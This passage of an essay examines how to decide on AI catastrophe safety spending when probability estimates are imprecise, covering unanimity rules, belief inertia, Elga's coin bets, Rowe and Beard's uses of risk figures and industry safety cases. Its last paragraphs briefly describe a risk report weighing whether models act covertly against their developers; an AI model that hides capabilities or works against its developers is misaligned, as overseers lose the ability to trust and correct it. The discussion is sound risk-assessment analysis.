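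But the answer depends on what we count. If we count only the gains and losses that the measure brings, doing nothing always scores zero, while buying the measure scores −$19 billion in the worst case, so the same rule now rejects it. With a single probability, changing what we count in this way would not change the decision.

When we count total losses, the rule also makes the decision depend entirely on the member with the highest risk estimate. The committee would approve this measure at any price below $1 trillion. If a forecaster who says 90% joined, that limit would rise to $9 trillion. Someone still has to decide who may join, and therefore which reference classes are reasonable enough to include.

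Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This is close to requiring unanimous approval from a committee in which one member puts the risk at 0%. That member would approve only measures that are worthwhile even if they prevent no catastrophe.

### Sets that are too wide

If we admit every probability that the evidence doesn't exclude, the range for AI catastrophe could run from 0 to 1, and new evidence would then never narrow it. Suppose we find evidence that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A starting probability of 1% rises to about 9%, and one of 10% rises to about 53%. But 0 and 1 don't change, and for every value in between, some starting probability moves to it, so the range is still 0 to 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*, and Vallinder suggests in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that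 the problem is quite general.

One answer is that nobody should start with such a range, or that a person who really knows nothing shouldn't expect to learn from it. Someone who starts with a narrower range can learn from evidence. If our committee's estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, evidence a little over 20 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would raise every estimate above 0.2%, and all the members would support the measure. Evidence about 56 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming would lower every estimate below 0.2%. But we have to give a reason for excluding numbers below 0.01%, and we can't get one from the evidence.

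Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, objects to imprecise credences of any width. In a version of his example, you can take either or both of two bets on a coin about which you know nothing:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so it seems you may refuse A and then refuse B, even though taking both would have won you $5 for certain. Elga argued that no good rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both. Chandler replied in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that one kind of rule does forbid it, and Elga later conceded this. Others think it is acceptable for a rule merely to permit refusing both.

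The example suggests that a government that acts only with unanimous support should compare packages of measures. One safety measure may be worthwhile only if AI turns out to be dangerous, and another only if it turns out to be safe, while the two together are worthwhile in either case. If the government considered them one at a time, it might reject both.

Bradley's thesis defends sets of probabilities and applies them to climate policy, but Bradley calls the resulting conclusions "largely negative" because deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

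### Which decisions need an exact figure?

*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) distinguishes three uses of a risk estimate. Predicting a danger, for example to price insurance or compare costs with benefits, requires an accurate figure. Setting priorities may need only a ranking of the dangers. Coordinating different groups may need only a bound they all accept.

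The $20 billion measure fits the last of these better than we might expect. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and the AI experts put it at 3%, both above 0.2%. If the groups could agree on 0.2% as a lower bound, they could support the measure without resolving the rest of their disagreement.

We can also rank dangers even when the estimates are very uncertain. Rowe and Beard cite an annual chance of 1 in 10 million for an asteroid impact that would cause extinction, or about 0.001% over a century. Even the lowest of our four figures for AI is ten times that. It is much less clear how AI ranks against accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, for which they cite a range of 0.001% to 7% per year. A ranking isn't enough to decide where to spend money, because that also depends on what the money would achieve.

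Rowe and Beard warn against treating a wide range as a reason to ignore a danger. In the nuclear case, they think the high upper end is a reason to give the danger more attention. That seems right when attention takes few resources. Using the same reasoning to justify a measure that takes many resources would amount to following the worst-case rule.

Words can replace a range, but they can hide important disagreements. In Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, "very unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 10%. All four of our figures for AI catastrophe fall within that range, so two officials could agree that a catastrophe is very unlikely and still disagree about the $20 billion.

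### What companies and governments do without a record

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. By Rowe and Beard's classification, an insurer needs a fairly exact figure, so insurers would have to choose their own reference classes.

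AI companies have mostly turned to written arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs of their most advanced models. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because AI systems become more complex in new ways as they grow more capable.

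Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in this way about models that might act against their developers' intentions. It builds the argument from eight main claims, several of which give likelihoods in words. For example, it says models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, this is better than a bare percentage, because a skeptic can see which claim to dispute. But a reader has to decide what number "very unlikely" stands for before using it in a cost-benefit table.

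The report also relies on a reference class when it cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models as one reason to think the newer ones are free of such misalignment. One limitation it lists is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case the earlier models would be the wrong class.
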